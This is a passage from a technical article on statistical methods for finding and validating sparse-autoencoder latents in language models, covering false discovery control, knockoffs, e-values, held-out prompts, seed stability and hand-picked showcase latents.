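and reports the first $k$ latents. To see why this works, suppose the researcher sets the threshold at $p_{(k)}$. Null latents would then produce at most about $m\,p_{(k)}$ matches on average, while the actual number of matches is $k$. The ratio $m\,p_{(k)}/k$ is therefore an estimate of the share of matches that are false, and the rule picks the longest list for which this estimate is at most $q$.

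Suppose 500 latents in a million are related to a behaviour, and a test at an uncorrected threshold of 0.001 detects 80% of them. The test finds 400 related latents and about 1,000 unrelated ones, so 71% of the discoveries are false. The table compares this result with those of the corrections on the same data, assuming one-sided tests, independent latents and equally strong effects.

| Procedure | p-value threshold | Related latents found | Null latents found | False share |
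|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.001 | 400 | 1,000 | 71% |
| Benjamini-Hochberg, 10% | 0.000025 | 225 | 25 | 10% |
| Bonferroni, 5% | 0.00000005 | 41 | 0.05 | 0.1% |

Benjamini-Hochberg finds more than five times as many related latents as Bonferroni, but it still misses over half of the 500. With twice as many prompts, Benjamini-Hochberg would find about 477 and Bonferroni about 296.

The 10% applies to the list as a whole. If an analyst follows up only the 20 of the 250 latents whose labels sound most relevant, the share of false discoveries among those 20 could be much higher. With Bonferroni, any selection from the list is safe, because there is a 95% probability that the whole list contains no false positives.

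The procedure's guarantee holds if the tests are independent or have a certain kind of positive dependence, as *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) explains. Tests on a dictionary's latents may not meet this condition. In SAEs that keep only the $k$ largest activations, for example, one latent can displace another, which creates negative dependence.

Even when the Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee holds, a single dataset can produce many false discoveries. Kanduri, Mamica and colleagues (2025, *Beware of counter-intuitive levels of false discoveries in datasets with strong intra-correlations*) applied the procedure to biological data in which no variable was related to the outcome. In more than 95% of datasets it correctly reported nothing. In the rest it sometimes reported up to 20% of all variables, and in one kind of data up to about 85%. The average still stays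 within the 5% limit because most datasets produce no false discoveries.

The same could happen with latents. If the behaviour labels match one latent by chance, they also match its near-duplicates, and each extra match relaxes the threshold for the next. A search could find nothing on 19 sets of prompts and thousands of latents on the twentieth, all of them false discoveries. An analyst who saw only the twentieth result might wrongly conclude from the number of latents that at least some were real.

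The *Benjamini-Yekutieli* version is valid under any dependence between the tests. It divides the threshold by $1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{m}$, which is about 14.4 for a million latents. In the example with 500 related latents, it would find about 90 instead of 225. Kanduri and colleagues found that it gave fewer and smaller bursts of false positives, but also detected fewer real effects.

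### Knockoffs

Enkhbayar was the first to apply *Model-X knockoffs* to SAE latents. The method creates a fake copy of each latent, called a knockoff, and checks whether the real latent is more useful than its copy for predicting the behaviour.

In a valid set of knockoffs, swapping any latents with their knockoffs leaves the joint distribution of all the activations unchanged, so each knockoff has the same relationships to the other latents as its original. The knockoffs must also contain no information about the behaviour label beyond what the real latents contain. A null latent is therefore statistically indistinguishable from its knockoff, even given the label, so a model fitted to both is equally likely to give either one more weight.

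Enkhbayar treats the activations as if they followed a multivariate normal (Gaussian) distribution. If $\mathbf{X}$ is the table of activations, with a row for each text, a column for each latent and every column centred on zero, and $\Sigma$ is its covariance matrix, the knockoffs are

$$\tilde{\mathbf{X}} = \mathbf{X}(I - s\Sigma^{-1}) + \mathbf{U}L^{\top}, \qquad LL^{\top} = 2sI - s^2\Sigma^{-1}$$

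where $\mathbf{U}$ is random normal noise. The result has the same covariances as the original table, except that the covariance between each latent and its own knockoff is lower than the latent's variance by $s$. A larger $s$ makes the copies easier to tell apart from the originals. But $s$ can be at most twice the smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma$, which is close to zero if any two latents are near-duplicates. One such pair can therefore make every knockoff almost identical to its original, and the method loses power for the whole set.

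Next, Enkhbayar fits a logistic regression that predicts the label from all the latents and knockoffs together, with a penalty that pushes weak coefficients to zero. The score of latent $j$ is the size of its coefficient minus the size of its knockoff's:

$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde{\beta}_j|$$

For a null latent, a positive score is as likely as an equally large negative one. The number of scores below $-t$ is therefore a good estimate of how many null latents score above $t$. The *knockoff+* rule picks the smallest threshold $t$ that satisfies

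$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le q$$

and selects every latent with a score of at least $t$. With valid knockoffs, this limits the false discovery rate to $q$ even if the latents depend on one another.

Because of the 1 in the numerator, the rule selects either no latents or at least $1/q$ latents, which is 10 at a target of 10% and 20 at 5%. If a dictionary represents a behaviour with only three latents, the rule can't return just those three at either target, however strong they are.

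Enkhbayar ran the knockoff method on 4,096 film-review sentences, each labelled positive or negative. Estimating the covariance requires more texts than latents, so the test covered only the 512 most active latents of Pythia-70M. Knockoffs for a million latents would require a covariance matrix with a trillion entries.

The 129 latents selected at the 10% target all had scores of at least 0.158. The rule implies that at most 11 latents scored $-0.158$ or lower. Enkhbayar writes that researchers can report "at most 10% of our 129 discoveries are false positives", but the guarantee applies to the average share of false positives over repeated experiments, so the share in any one list can be higher.

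### Whether the other 75% are noise

Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the 512 latents carry information about sentiment and that the other 75% are "noise or spurious correlations". The result doesn't support the claim about the other 75%, because controlling false discoveries doesn't limit how many related latents the method misses. In the example with 500 related latents, Benjamini-Hochberg missed 275 of them, and it would be wrong to call those noise.

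The published scores don't settle the question either. Of the 383 unselected latents, 203 had a positive score and 180 had a score of zero or below. If they were all null and the knockoffs were valid, positive and negative scores should be about equally common. The slight excess of positive scores could come from weak real signals or from chance.

Knockoffs also test each latent against the null hypothesis that it adds no information about the label beyond what the other 511 provide. This is a narrower test than whether the latent is associated with sentiment. If two latents are exact copies that respond to words of praise, neither adds anything to the other, so the null hypothesis is true for both even though both track sentiment. The regression splits the effect between near-copies, so both may score too low to be selected. Some of the 383 unselected latents may therefore be good sentiment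 detectors that overlap with others.

The normal distribution is a poor model of sparse activations, which also casts doubt on the 129 selected latents. Two of the ten highest-scoring latents were active on only 5.2% and 6.5% of inputs. Their real activations are mostly exactly zero, while their knockoffs take a continuous range of values, including negative ones. Swapping the two would visibly change the data, which violates the first property of valid knockoffs. Enkhbayar acknowledges in the abstract that the guarantee depends on the Gaussian model, but later describes it as independent of the underlying distribution. The actual false discovery rate could be above or below 10%.

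Enkhbayar's classifier correctly labelled 77.4% of the sentences it was fitted to, well above the 50% expected from guessing. Enkhbayar presents this as further evidence that the latents carry real signal, but some of the accuracy could come from overfitting. The classifier has 1,024 inputs (512 latents and 512 knockoffs), and an ordinary least-squares classifier with 1,024 inputs of pure noise would correctly label about 72% of the 4,096 sentences it was fitted to. The penalty in Enkhbayar's regression reduces this overfitting, but without accuracy on new sentences it's impossible to say how much of the 77.4% reflects real signal.

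Enkhbayar also used a single random seed. Knockoffs contain random noise, so a run with another seed could select different latents from the same sentences.

### E-values

In *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* (2026), Khera instead tests whether the model needs a latent to perform a task. For each candidate, Khera uses a paired ablation, which compares the model's output on the same prompt with and without the latent. Khera expresses the evidence from these comparisons as an *e-value* rather than a p-value.

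An e-value is a non-negative number whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. Ramdas and Wang (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, present it as an alternative to the p-value for experiments that researchers monitor while they are running. It can be understood as the amount of money a gambler has after starting with $1 and betting against the null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is true, the bets are fair or unfavourable, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of turning $1 into $20 or more. An e-value of 20 is therefore enough to reject a single null hypothesis at the 5% level.

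Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, uses bets of this kind to evaluate interventions on neural networks. Applied to ablation, let $D_t$ be how much removing the latent reduces the model's score on prompt $t$, on a scale from $-1$ to $1$. The null hypothesis is that the average reduction is zero or less. After $n$ prompts, the gambler has

$$E_n = \prod_{t=1}^{n}(1 + \lambda_t D_t)$$

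where $\lambda_t$, between 0 and 1, is the share of the money staked on prompt $t$. The analyst can set each stake using the earlier results but not the current one. If ablation lowers the score by 0.2 on every prompt and the stake is always 0.5, the money grows by 10% per prompt.

This lets the analyst check the results after every prompt and stop at any time. If the null hypothesis is true, the probability that the money ever reaches $20 is at most 5%. Ordinary p-values don't have this property. An analyst who tests after every 100 prompts, up to 1,000, and stops at the first p-value below 0.05 has a false-positive rate of about 19%.

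To test many latents, Khera uses the *e-BH* rule introduced by Wang and Ramdas. The researcher sorts the e-values of the $K$ candidates from largest to smallest, $e_{[1]} \ge \dots \ge e_{[K]}$, finds the largest $k$ for which

$$e_{[k]} \ge \frac{K}{k\,\alpha}$$

and reports the first $k$ latents. This is the Benjamini-Hochberg rule with $1/e$ in place of the p-value, but it limits the false discovery rate to $\alpha$ under any dependence, with no further correction. *Elementary proofs of several results on false discovery rate* (2022) gives a short proof. If the rule reports $R$ latents, each has an e-value of at least $K/(R\alpha)$, so $1/R$ is at most $\alpha e/K$. Each false discovery adds $1/R$ to the false share, which gives

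$$\text{false share} = \sum_{\text{null, reported}} \frac{1}{R} \;\le\; \frac{\alpha}{K}\sum_{\text{null}} e_i$$

Each null e-value has mean at most 1, so the right-hand side has mean at most $\alpha$. This holds even if the latents are dependent, because the mean of a sum is always the sum of the means.

The guarantee also allows some selection afterwards. According to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference*, a researcher can choose any $S$ candidate latents whose e-values are all above $K/(S\alpha)$, although the equivalent isn't true of p-values. An analyst using e-values can therefore keep only the latents with relevant labels if they pass the higher threshold for the shorter list.

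Khera tested 89 candidate latents of GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, a task in which the model reads that John gives something to someone and has to name the other person in the sentence. At a target false discovery rate of 5%, e-BH found six latents, and the published descriptions of five of them directly match the structure of the task. In ten runs on artificial data with known answers, e-BH made no false discoveries, which fits its guarantee and suggests that the method is cautious.

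Gaussian knockoffs found no latents on the same GPT-2 data, but they test for association rather than for an effect of ablation, so this result doesn't show that they are less sensitive. The minimum list size may also explain the result. If Khera used the knockoff+ rule at the same 5% target, it had to return either no latents or at least 20, so it could not have returned six.

### The evidence e-BH needs

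The table shows the smallest e-value that every reported latent must reach at a target of 5%.

| Latents reported | 89 candidates | 1,000,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,780 | 20,000,000 |
| 6 | 297 | 3,333,333 |
| 50 | 36 | 400,000 |

Khera's six latents must each have had an e-value of at least 297. Finding six among a million latents would require an e-value of more than 3.3 million for each. That is attainable because e-values multiply from one prompt to the next. At 10% growth per prompt, an e-value reaches 297 after 60 prompts and 3.3 million after 158.

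The larger problem is computing time. One run of the model on a prompt gives the activations of every latent in a layer, but an ablation test needs a separate run for each latent. Testing a million latents on 158 prompts each would take 158 million runs. The method therefore suits a shortlist better than a full dictionary. Asiaee suggests saving more time by dropping clearly weak candidates early.

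The guarantee covers the 89 shortlisted candidates only if the researcher chose them without using the prompts in the ablation test. Otherwise the bets are no longer fair, because the chosen latents may have done well on those prompts by chance.

Stopping at any time also requires that one latent's past results not help predict another's future results, because the decision to stop depends on the results for all the latents. *Anytime-valid FDR control with the stopped e-BH procedure* (Wang, Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2025) shows that e-BH can otherwise lose its guarantee. Drawing each prompt independently avoids the problem.

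Wang and Ramdas note that p-values often detect more than e-values when the p-values' assumptions are true. Converting p-values into e-values also loses sensitivity. With one simple formula they give, $e = 1/\sqrt{p} - 1$, an e-value of 297 requires a p-value of about 0.00001, whereas Benjamini-Hochberg would accept six latents out of 89 with p-values of 0.003.

### Real associations with the wrong cause

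All these procedures limit false rejections of the null hypothesis that the researcher tests, usually that the latent has no association with the behaviour. A confounded latent, like the one for "wait", is associated with the behaviour, so rejecting the null hypothesis for it is correct.

The strongest of the 146 latents that Moghadasi and Ghaderi found had a mean activation about 56 times higher on prompts that GPT-2 got wrong, with a corrected p-value below $10^{-10}$. Its automated label refers to cryptographic keys. Each prompt described one person giving another one of eight objects, and the latent was active almost only when the object was "the keys". GPT-2 failed on 93% of those prompts and on 7.5% of the others. The latent's association with failure is real, but removing it didn't improve the model's answers.

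More data can make this problem worse. In *Exploratory Causal Inference in SAEnce*, Mencattini, Cadei and Locatello (2025) study experiments in which researchers search SAE latents for the effects of a treatment. They prove that as the sample grows, every latent that responds to the effect at all eventually passes even a Bonferroni correction, including latents that mainly track something else. For example, if a treatment shifts a latent's mean by 0.01 standard deviations, about 1.2 million independent samples split equally between two groups give that latent an even chance of passing a Bonferroni correction for a million latents. Requiring a minimum effect size excludes such latents, but not the one for "keys", which had a very large effect.

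Changing the null hypothesis can help more. Mencattini and colleagues first select the latent with the strongest effect, then retest the others among samples where that latent has similar values, and repeat until nothing is significant. This removes latents that appear to have an effect only because they correlate with one already selected. A permutation test can also control for a known confound. If Moghadasi and Ghaderi shuffled the labels only among prompts with the same object, the "keys" latent would lose most or all of its advantage, because within that group it was active on both failures and successes. But a researcher can only do this after realizing that the object matters.

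## Choosing latents on some prompts and testing them on others

With a correction for multiple comparisons, a researcher can search for latents and test them on the same prompts, but the threshold becomes very strict. Alternatively, the researcher can choose latents on one set of prompts and test them on *held-out prompts*, which were not used to choose them. A null latent that reached the top of the list by luck is no more likely than any other null latent to do well on the held-out prompts.

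### Circular analysis

An analysis is *circular* when a researcher uses the same data to choose something and to measure it. Neuroscientists also call this *double dipping*, and two papers from 2009 showed how common it was in brain imaging. Measuring the chosen latents again on the same prompts overstates their association with the behaviour because of the winner's curse.

Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009), in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, investigated why many studies reported correlations above 0.8 between brain activity and personality or emotion. With typical reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.8 for the two measures, even a perfect underlying relationship would give a correlation of only about 0.75. Researchers behind 53 articles explained their methods. In 28 of these articles, the researchers had picked voxels for their correlation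 with the personality measure and then reported the correlation in those same voxels.

Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, found circular analyses in 42% of the 134 functional MRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008. They showed that splitting the data doesn't help if the split comes after the selection. They chose voxels using all their data, then trained a classifier on half of it and tested it on the other half. The classifier seemed to identify both the kind of object a person was looking at and the task the person was doing, with over 90% accuracy. It did equally well on random numbers, where the true accuracy is 50%. When they chose voxels independently of the test data, accuracy fell to chance for the task and to about 75% for the kind of object, which was still significant.

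The same mistake is easy to make with latents. Suppose none of a million latents is related to a behaviour, and a researcher picks the 20 that correlate most strongly with it over 200 prompts. Each will have a correlation of about 0.30 by chance. If the latents are independent, a classifier that adds up their standardized activations will be right on about 92% of the prompts. Testing the classifier on 100 of the 200 prompts, set aside after the latents were chosen, gives the same 92%, because those prompts helped to choose the latents. On new prompts, the classifier would be right half the time.

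Correcting for multiple comparisons during a search doesn't prevent bias in later measurements on the same data. Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a brain region that was equally active in conditions A and B and inactive in condition D. They located the region by comparing A with D, with a proper family-wise correction, and then compared A with B inside it. The difference was significant at the 0.05 level in 20 of 100 simulations instead of the expected 5, because voxels with high noise in condition A were more likely to pass the search.

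### What splitting gains and costs

Splitting the prompts reduces the number of tests to correct for. A researcher can screen a million latents on one half of the prompts and test the best 20 on the other half. The correction then covers only those 20 tests, so the Bonferroni threshold for a 5% family-wise error rate rises from $5 \times 10^{-8}$ to $0.05/20 = 0.0025$.

Splitting the prompts can make real latents harder to find, because they must first pass a screening that uses only half the data. For example, suppose there are 200 prompts and one latent with a true correlation of 0.3 among a million null ones. Without a split, the latent passes the Bonferroni threshold if its measured correlation is at least 0.37, which happens in about 15% of samples. With a split, it needs a correlation of about 0.40 on the first 100 prompts to reach the top 20, and then 0.28 on the other 100 to pass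 the test. It meets both requirements in only about 8% of samples, or about 10% if 200 latents are carried forward instead of 20. The difference between the methods shrinks as the number of prompts grows, and with 1,000 prompts either one finds the latent more than 99% of the time.

The main benefit of a split is that the result depends on fewer assumptions. A few thousand shuffles of the labels are enough to check a p-value near 0.0025, whereas a p-value near 5 in 100 million usually relies on a formula that can be badly wrong for rarely active latents. A rare latent also needs fewer activations to pass the test. If half of a large held-out set is positive, it needs 9 activations in that set, all on positive prompts, instead of the 25 it would need in a search of a million latents. The researcher can also use the prompts for choosing latents in any way, including trying several search statistics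 and reading examples, without making the test invalid.

The winner's curse also doesn't inflate the held-out correlations, as long as the researcher reports all 20. Reporting only the latents that pass the second threshold brings back some of the inflation.

### Reusing the held-out prompts

Tests on held-out prompts are valid when the researcher chose them before seeing any results from those prompts. If the researcher uses one result to choose the next test, that test is no longer independent of the held-out prompts.

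In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated the problem with 10,000 variables of pure noise, 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples. They kept the variables whose correlation with a random label had the same sign in both sets and was at least 0.01 in size. A classifier built from the 500 strongest scored over 63% on the held-out set, although no classifier could be expected to exceed 50% on new data. Each variable's held-out correlation averaged only about 0.015 in size, but the classifier used the sign that matched the held-out data for all 500, so their small contributions added up. A researcher makes the same mistake by keeping the latents that succeed on held-out prompts, building a classifier from them, and reporting its accuracy on those same prompts.

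Testing on a third set of prompts, unused until the end, avoids this. If new prompts are expensive, the researcher can limit how much each test reveals. Dwork and colleagues' algorithm, *Thresholdout*, compares a result on the training data with the same result on the held-out data. If the two are close, it returns the training result, so the researcher learns only that the held-out result is close to it. If they differ, it returns the held-out result with random noise added, which uses up one of a fixed number of such answers. On the noise data, this prevented overfitting to the held-out set.

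Nakkiran and Błasiok (2018), in *The Generic Holdout*, propose revealing even less, only whether a hypothesis passed or failed. If the researcher stops at the first pass, every earlier answer was "fail", so the answers could not have changed which hypothesis came next. A Bonferroni correction for the maximum number of attempts is therefore enough, for example a threshold of 0.0005 for up to 100 attempts. If the researcher also saw the p-values, they could choose latents similar to those that nearly passed and exploit the same chance pattern.

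Nakkiran and Błasiok also suggest that journals keep part of a widely used dataset secret and check each accepted finding against it. The same safeguard could help with a public collection of labelled prompts, since many groups may search it one after another.

### Hypotheses tested on held-out text

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) built a split of this kind into HypotheSAEs, a method that searches for properties of a text that predict an outcome. They used it to look for what predicts how often people click on a headline, how many stars a restaurant review gives, and which party a speaker in the US Congress belongs to. These outcomes are human behaviour rather than a language model's, but the search has the same steps.

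The method first trains an SAE with about 1,000 latents on *embeddings*, lists of numbers that each represent the meaning of one text. A regression with a penalty on its coefficients then selects exactly 20 latents that predict the outcome. GPT-4o generates three labels for each latent, and the method keeps the one that best predicts the latent's activation. These steps use only the training and validation texts (8,800 and 1,000 for the headlines).

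For the final test, a smaller language model marks which held-out texts have each labelled property. There are 4,400 held-out examples for headlines, 10,000 for reviews and 12,000 for speeches. Movva and colleagues then fit a regression of the outcome on all 20 properties and count those with a p-value below 0.0025. On each dataset, 15 of the 20 were significant, or 45 of 60 in total. Three other methods got totals of 24, 23 and 20. Two of them were trained on at most 20,000 texts because they were so expensive to run, which may explain part of the gap on the two larger datasets. With simpler components in place of the SAE and the rest of the method unchanged, the best version got 30.

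The final test doesn't use the latents' activations at all, so it tests the label directly. This matters because a latent can predict an outcome when its label doesn't. Movva and colleagues define the *separation score* $S$ as the difference in the average outcome between texts with and without a property, and prove that

$$|S(\text{label}) - S(\text{latent})| \le \frac{1-a}{b}$$

Here $a$ is the lower of two shares: the share of texts with the property that activate the latent, and the share of texts activating the latent that have the property. The denominator $b$ is close to 1 for rare properties. The labels' average F1 score, which combines the two shares, was 0.84, so for a typical label the two separation scores could differ by 0.16 or more. Fourteen of the 15 significant headline properties had separation scores of 0.16 or less. With scores that small, a latent can be predictive even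 if its label isn't, so only the held-out test can confirm that the label is predictive.

These effects are small. Each significant headline property, used alone, had an *AUC* between 0.51 and 0.58. The AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.

The held-out texts come from the same source as the training texts, so they have the same confounds. In the headline data, topic is not a confound because each comparison is between two headlines for the same article. For the speeches, Movva and colleagues ran a larger search with 100 hypotheses and found 33 to be significant. Of those 33, 28 still predicted the speaker's party after controlling for 300 phrases that earlier researchers had linked to the parties.

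### Adding latents to a researcher's toolkit

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether latents help detect a concept the researcher already knows. They collected 113 datasets, with questions such as whether a headline was on the front page or whether a place is in Manhattan. For each dataset, they ran Gemma 2 9B on the texts and recorded activations at the last token. They chose the 16 or 128 latents whose mean activation differed most between positive and negative training texts, and trained a classifier on those latents. For comparison, they trained five kinds of classifier directly on the model's activations. The test sets had 1,945 texts on average.

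Adding a method to a toolkit can never lower the best test score, so choosing the best method by test score can make even a useless addition seem to help. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore chose the best method for each dataset on validation data and reported only that method's test score, an approach they call the "quiver of arrows". The SAE classifiers scored best on validation data for 14 of the 113 datasets, but adding them to the toolkit slightly lowered the average test score. The classifiers also gave no meaningful improvement when training texts were scarce or when one answer was much more common than the other.

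Kantamneni and colleagues used average test scores to decide which SAEs to include, so the test data were not completely held out. That should have favoured the SAE classifiers, so it doesn't weaken the negative result. But they worked at the layer where the ordinary classifiers did best, which may have favoured the ordinary classifiers.

Testing on held-out data also doesn't correct for a weak baseline. On a subset of 60 datasets, Kantamneni and colleagues let the SAE classifiers use each latent's maximum over all tokens. These classifiers beat the ordinary last-token classifiers on 19.6% of the datasets. That share fell to 8.7% when the ordinary classifiers could also use all the tokens.

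Many of the chosen latents performed well on unseen texts, so the study doesn't show that they were chance matches. One latent that responds to Italian concepts had an AUC of 0.989 for recognizing places in Italy.

### How different the held-out prompts should be

A random split removes chance matches but not a dataset's confounds. In one of Kantamneni and colleagues' datasets, the task was to distinguish ChatGPT text from human text. A single latent had a test AUC of 0.82, but it was active mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The ChatGPT texts were more likely to end in a full stop and the human texts in a space, and the classifier used only the last token. The test texts had the same pattern, so the split could not reveal the problem.

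Held-out prompts can expose a confound only if they differ from the original prompts in a way that removes it. The table lists the options roughly from least to most demanding.

| Held-out test | Errors it can detect | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| New prompts from the same template or dataset | Chance matches | Any confound in the template or dataset |
| New wording | Latents that respond to particular words or sentence patterns | Confounds of topic or style |
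| New domain | Latents that respond to one topic or source | Confounds common to both domains |
| New language or model | Latents tied to one language, findings tied to one model | Confounds that carry over in translation or between models |
| Another dictionary | Latents that depend on one SAE's training run | Confounds, and chance matches if the prompts are the same |

Tests with new wording need a suitable baseline. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines how transforming a prompt changes latents. On held-out variants, the selected latents changed in the expected direction at a rate of 0.952, compared with 0.758 for random sets of the same size from the same candidates. Comparing the selected latents with a chance rate of 0.5 would therefore overstate their advantage.

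New combinations of familiar concepts can be harder for SAEs to handle than new wording. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) gives a small example with three variables, two of which are active at a time. SAEs trained on the first and second variables together, and on the second and third together, failed to reconstruct the first and third together. Similarly, a latent might detect a familiar kind of deception but miss it in an unfamiliar setting.

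When latents are tested on a new domain, the SAE's training data also matter. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares SAEs for a 70-billion-parameter and an 8-billion-parameter model. Latents from the larger model classified text properties better on data similar to the SAE's training text, but the two sets of latents did about equally well on other data.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether a latent that detects the phrase "living room" in English also works in French. Its AUC was 0.99 on unseen English texts but 0.64 on French translations, and it wasn't active on the French phrase. This means that the latent responds to an English phrase rather than to the concept of a living room, but it doesn't make the English result a chance match. Whether the latent counts as a false discovery therefore depends on what the researcher claimed.

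This was one of eight datasets whose test texts they changed, for example by translating them or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. The SAE classifiers generally lost more accuracy than ordinary ones. To see whether confounds were responsible, they had a language model rank eight latents by how relevant their labels were to the task. Keeping only the most relevant latent raised the AUC by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, far less than it had fallen on the changed texts. Most of the loss therefore came from relevant latents that did not work on the new texts.

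A latent belongs to one model, so a researcher can't test it directly on another. Instead, they have to repeat the search on the second model and see whether it leads to the same conclusion, as Kantamneni and colleagues did for their main results with Llama 3.1 8B.

### Finding the same latent in another dictionary

An SAE's training starts from random weights, which are set by a number called the *seed*. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that many latents do not appear again after training with another seed, though one might expect a latent to reappear if it reflects something real in the model.

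They trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in the seed and matched each latent in one with a latent in the other. Two matched latents counted as shared if both their encoder directions and their decoder directions had a *cosine similarity* of at least 0.7, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. This threshold is far above chance. In the 768 dimensions of the small Pythia model they used, the closest of 32,768 random directions to a given direction would have a similarity of only about 0.15.

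For that model, Pythia-160M, 42% of the 32,768 latents were shared, compared with 30% for a dictionary of 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B. Even with nine SAEs for the Pythia model, about 35% of latents appeared in only one. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap. SAEs that keep the $k$ largest activations overlapped less than those with a sparsity penalty.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 latents each on one layer of GPT-2. The average latent reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. This is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, but the model, layer and matching rule were different. Most latents reappeared in nearly every SAE, a smaller group reappeared in almost none, and few were in between.

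This comparison is also of little use unless the dictionaries are independent. Paulo and Belrose report that every SAE in the Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed, so matches between its layers may be partly due to that shared seed. According to *Aligned Training* (2026), shared starting weights also explain the stability reported for one alternative SAE design.

The forum post *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* compares dictionaries of different sizes more roughly. Templeton and colleagues had published lists of safety-related latents from their dictionaries of 1 million and 34 million latents. The post found counterparts on the second list for 7 of 22 latents from the first, including those for biological weapons and for planning terrorist attacks. It found none for the other 15, which included latents for phishing, political revolution and spying on someone.

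The post offers only weak evidence for its conclusion that SAEs don't find a consistent set of latents. One commenter objected that the lists were not exhaustive and was 80% confident that the larger dictionary contained at least some of the missing latents. A latent in a small dictionary can also split into several narrower ones in a larger dictionary, and none of these would match its label. Loose matches could have the opposite effect and make the dictionaries look more alike than they are. For example, the post pairs "Seeming benign but being dangerous underneath" with descriptions of people deceiving others. Running the same texts through both dictionaries would be a better test than comparing labels.

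### Whether a latent that does not recur is spurious

A latent that appears in only one SAE can still have a real association with a behaviour. Its activation is a fixed function of the model's activations, so if it predicts the behaviour on new prompts, retraining the SAE doesn't change that. Paulo and Belrose found that many unshared latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations. Its label predicted its activation with 86.5% accuracy, but its closest match in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10.

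Gerasimov and colleagues offer an explanation. The unstable latents in different SAEs point in different directions, but together they cover much the same region of the activation space. An SAE can choose its directions within such a region in many ways, just as a mapmaker can lay a grid over a field at any angle. In that case the information is real, but the particular latent that carries it depends partly on chance in training. A researcher could still claim that the latent predicts the behaviour, but not that it corresponds to a separate concept in the model.

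On average, though, removing unstable latents reduced the accuracy of the SAE's reconstruction far less than removing stable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents. Labels referred to fragments of words for 38.9% of unstable latents, compared with 11.3% of stable ones. A latent's failure to recur is therefore a reason to check whether it responds only to surface patterns in the text.

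Recurrence doesn't show that a latent is related to the behaviour either. A latent for the word "wait" could reappear with every seed and still be unrelated to reasoning. Even a chance match will recur if the researcher searches a second dictionary with the same prompts, because a near-identical latent will have near-identical activations on them. To rule out chance, the researcher also has to test the second dictionary's latent on new prompts.

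## Showcase features and the labels attached to them

Papers about SAEs usually present a handful of latents in detail, each with a short label and some of the texts that activate it most. The examples are often striking, but what a reader can conclude from them is limited because the researchers chose which latents to show and each label was chosen from many possible descriptions.

### What one good example can establish

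A hand-picked latent can support the claim that a dictionary contains at least one latent of a certain kind (an *existence claim*). If a latent responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and passes tests on new prompts, the dictionary contains such a latent, no matter how many others the researchers looked at first.

A showcase latent can't support a *prevalence claim* about what share of latents are like it. The largest dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained has about 12 million live latents. If only one in a thousand had a clear meaning, there would still be about 12,000 clear latents, far more than any paper could show. Twenty perfect examples would look the same whether clear latents made up 0.1% of the dictionary or 90%.

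A good example also doesn't show how reliably the method finds a latent for a given concept. To measure that, researchers have to fix a list of concepts, look for each one and count the failures. Templeton and colleagues did this with the boroughs of London. Claude 3 Sonnet could name them all, but they found latents for only about 60% in the largest dictionary. For each concept, they took the five latents most active on its name, had Claude label them, and asked a person whether any label specifically referred to the concept.

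"Scaling Monosemanticity" found that rarer concepts were less likely to have their own latent. With 12 million live latents, a concept whose name appeared about once in 12 million tokens had a roughly even chance of having one. A search for a rarer concept may return only latents for related concepts.

### The latents in *Scaling Monosemanticity*

Templeton and colleagues begin with four latents, for the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, tourist attractions and transit infrastructure. They say they chose latents with straightforward meanings because an automated check would be more reliable for these, and that the four are not representative.

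*Scaling Monosemanticity* tested whether the concept is present when the latent is active. It collected about 1,000 activations of each latent, and Claude 3 Opus rated how well the label fitted each one, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). The labels fitted strong activations very well and weak ones less well. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge latent responded weakly to other San Francisco landmarks.

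Testing whether the latent is active whenever the concept is present was harder because it requires an unbiased collection of texts about the concept. As a basic check, "Scaling Monosemanticity" used the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages. The bridge latent had the highest average activation of any latent on every version. When the latent was set to ten times its maximum activation, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

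Templeton and colleagues tested a latent for errors in code more thoroughly. It was active on a misspelled variable name in Python, so it might have detected typos in general or only Python bugs. It was also active on similar bugs in two other programming languages and on division by zero, but not on a misspelling in an English sentence. Each of these tests could have ruled out a possible label, which more examples of misspelled Python variables could not have done. They still don't claim that the latent covers every kind of error.

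A broader comparison used 100 latents and 100 neurons picked at random. Claude 3 Opus labelled each one, then used the label to predict its activations on held-out text. The predictions were significantly better for the latents. This is a fair comparison of typical latents with typical neurons, but it doesn't show that most latents have accurate labels.

### Casper's criticism and the defence of case studies

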